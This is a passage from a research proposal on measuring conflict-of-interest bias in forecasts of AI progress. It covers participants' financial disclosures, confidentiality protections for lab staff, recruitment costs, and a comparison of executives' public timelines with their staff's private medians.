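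**Financial disclosures.** After making their forecasts, participants would report any shares or options in their employer, in broad bands such as $100,000 to $1 million. They would also report stakes in other AI companies, including former employers, and any recent job offers from labs. Researchers and academics would list their grants from the past five years, naming each funder and the share of their salary that each grant pays. The team could then check whether slant grows with the size of a person's stake. Such a pattern wouldn't prove that money causes slant, because people with the most shares usually joined earliest and may have been the strongest believers.

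Lab employees who take part would need protection, because they have signed confidentiality agreements and even a probability can reveal something. If 15 employees of one lab all put the chance of a major breakthrough by June at 95 percent, competitors will draw conclusions. Alphabet and Meta are also publicly traded, so their employees' forecasts could count as inside information. The organisers would therefore need each lab's written agreement that taking part doesn't break its rules, and independent legal advice for participants.

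A university with no funding from AI labs could hold the data, store names separately from answers, and destroy the link between them when the study ends. It would publish no figures for groups of fewer than ten people, and it would delay results on unreleased models until the models are public or a year has passed. Participants could still skip questions, but the form should let them say when they are doing so because of inside knowledge, so that researchers can count how often this happens and on which questions.

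A lab might refuse permission, and the labs that agree may be the ones with the least to hide. Recruitment would also be hard. Only 3.5 percent of the industry experts LEAP invited took part. At that rate, recruiting 100 lab staff would take about 2,900 invitations, and lab staff have been less willing than others to take part. Higher pay might help. Fees of $1,000 for lab staff, $500 for the other experts and $200 for students would total $320,000, less than half of what LEAP would pay its 339 experts for a full year.

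The study would still miss the labs' chief executives, whose public claims matter most. Each lab has only one, so readers could easily guess who gave a published confidential answer. The researchers could compare each executive's public date with the confidential median of the lab's own staff, if at least ten staff members took part. If Anthropic's staff privately said 2035 while Amodei publicly said 2028, he might be slanting his forecast, or he might know about plans that most of his staff haven't seen.
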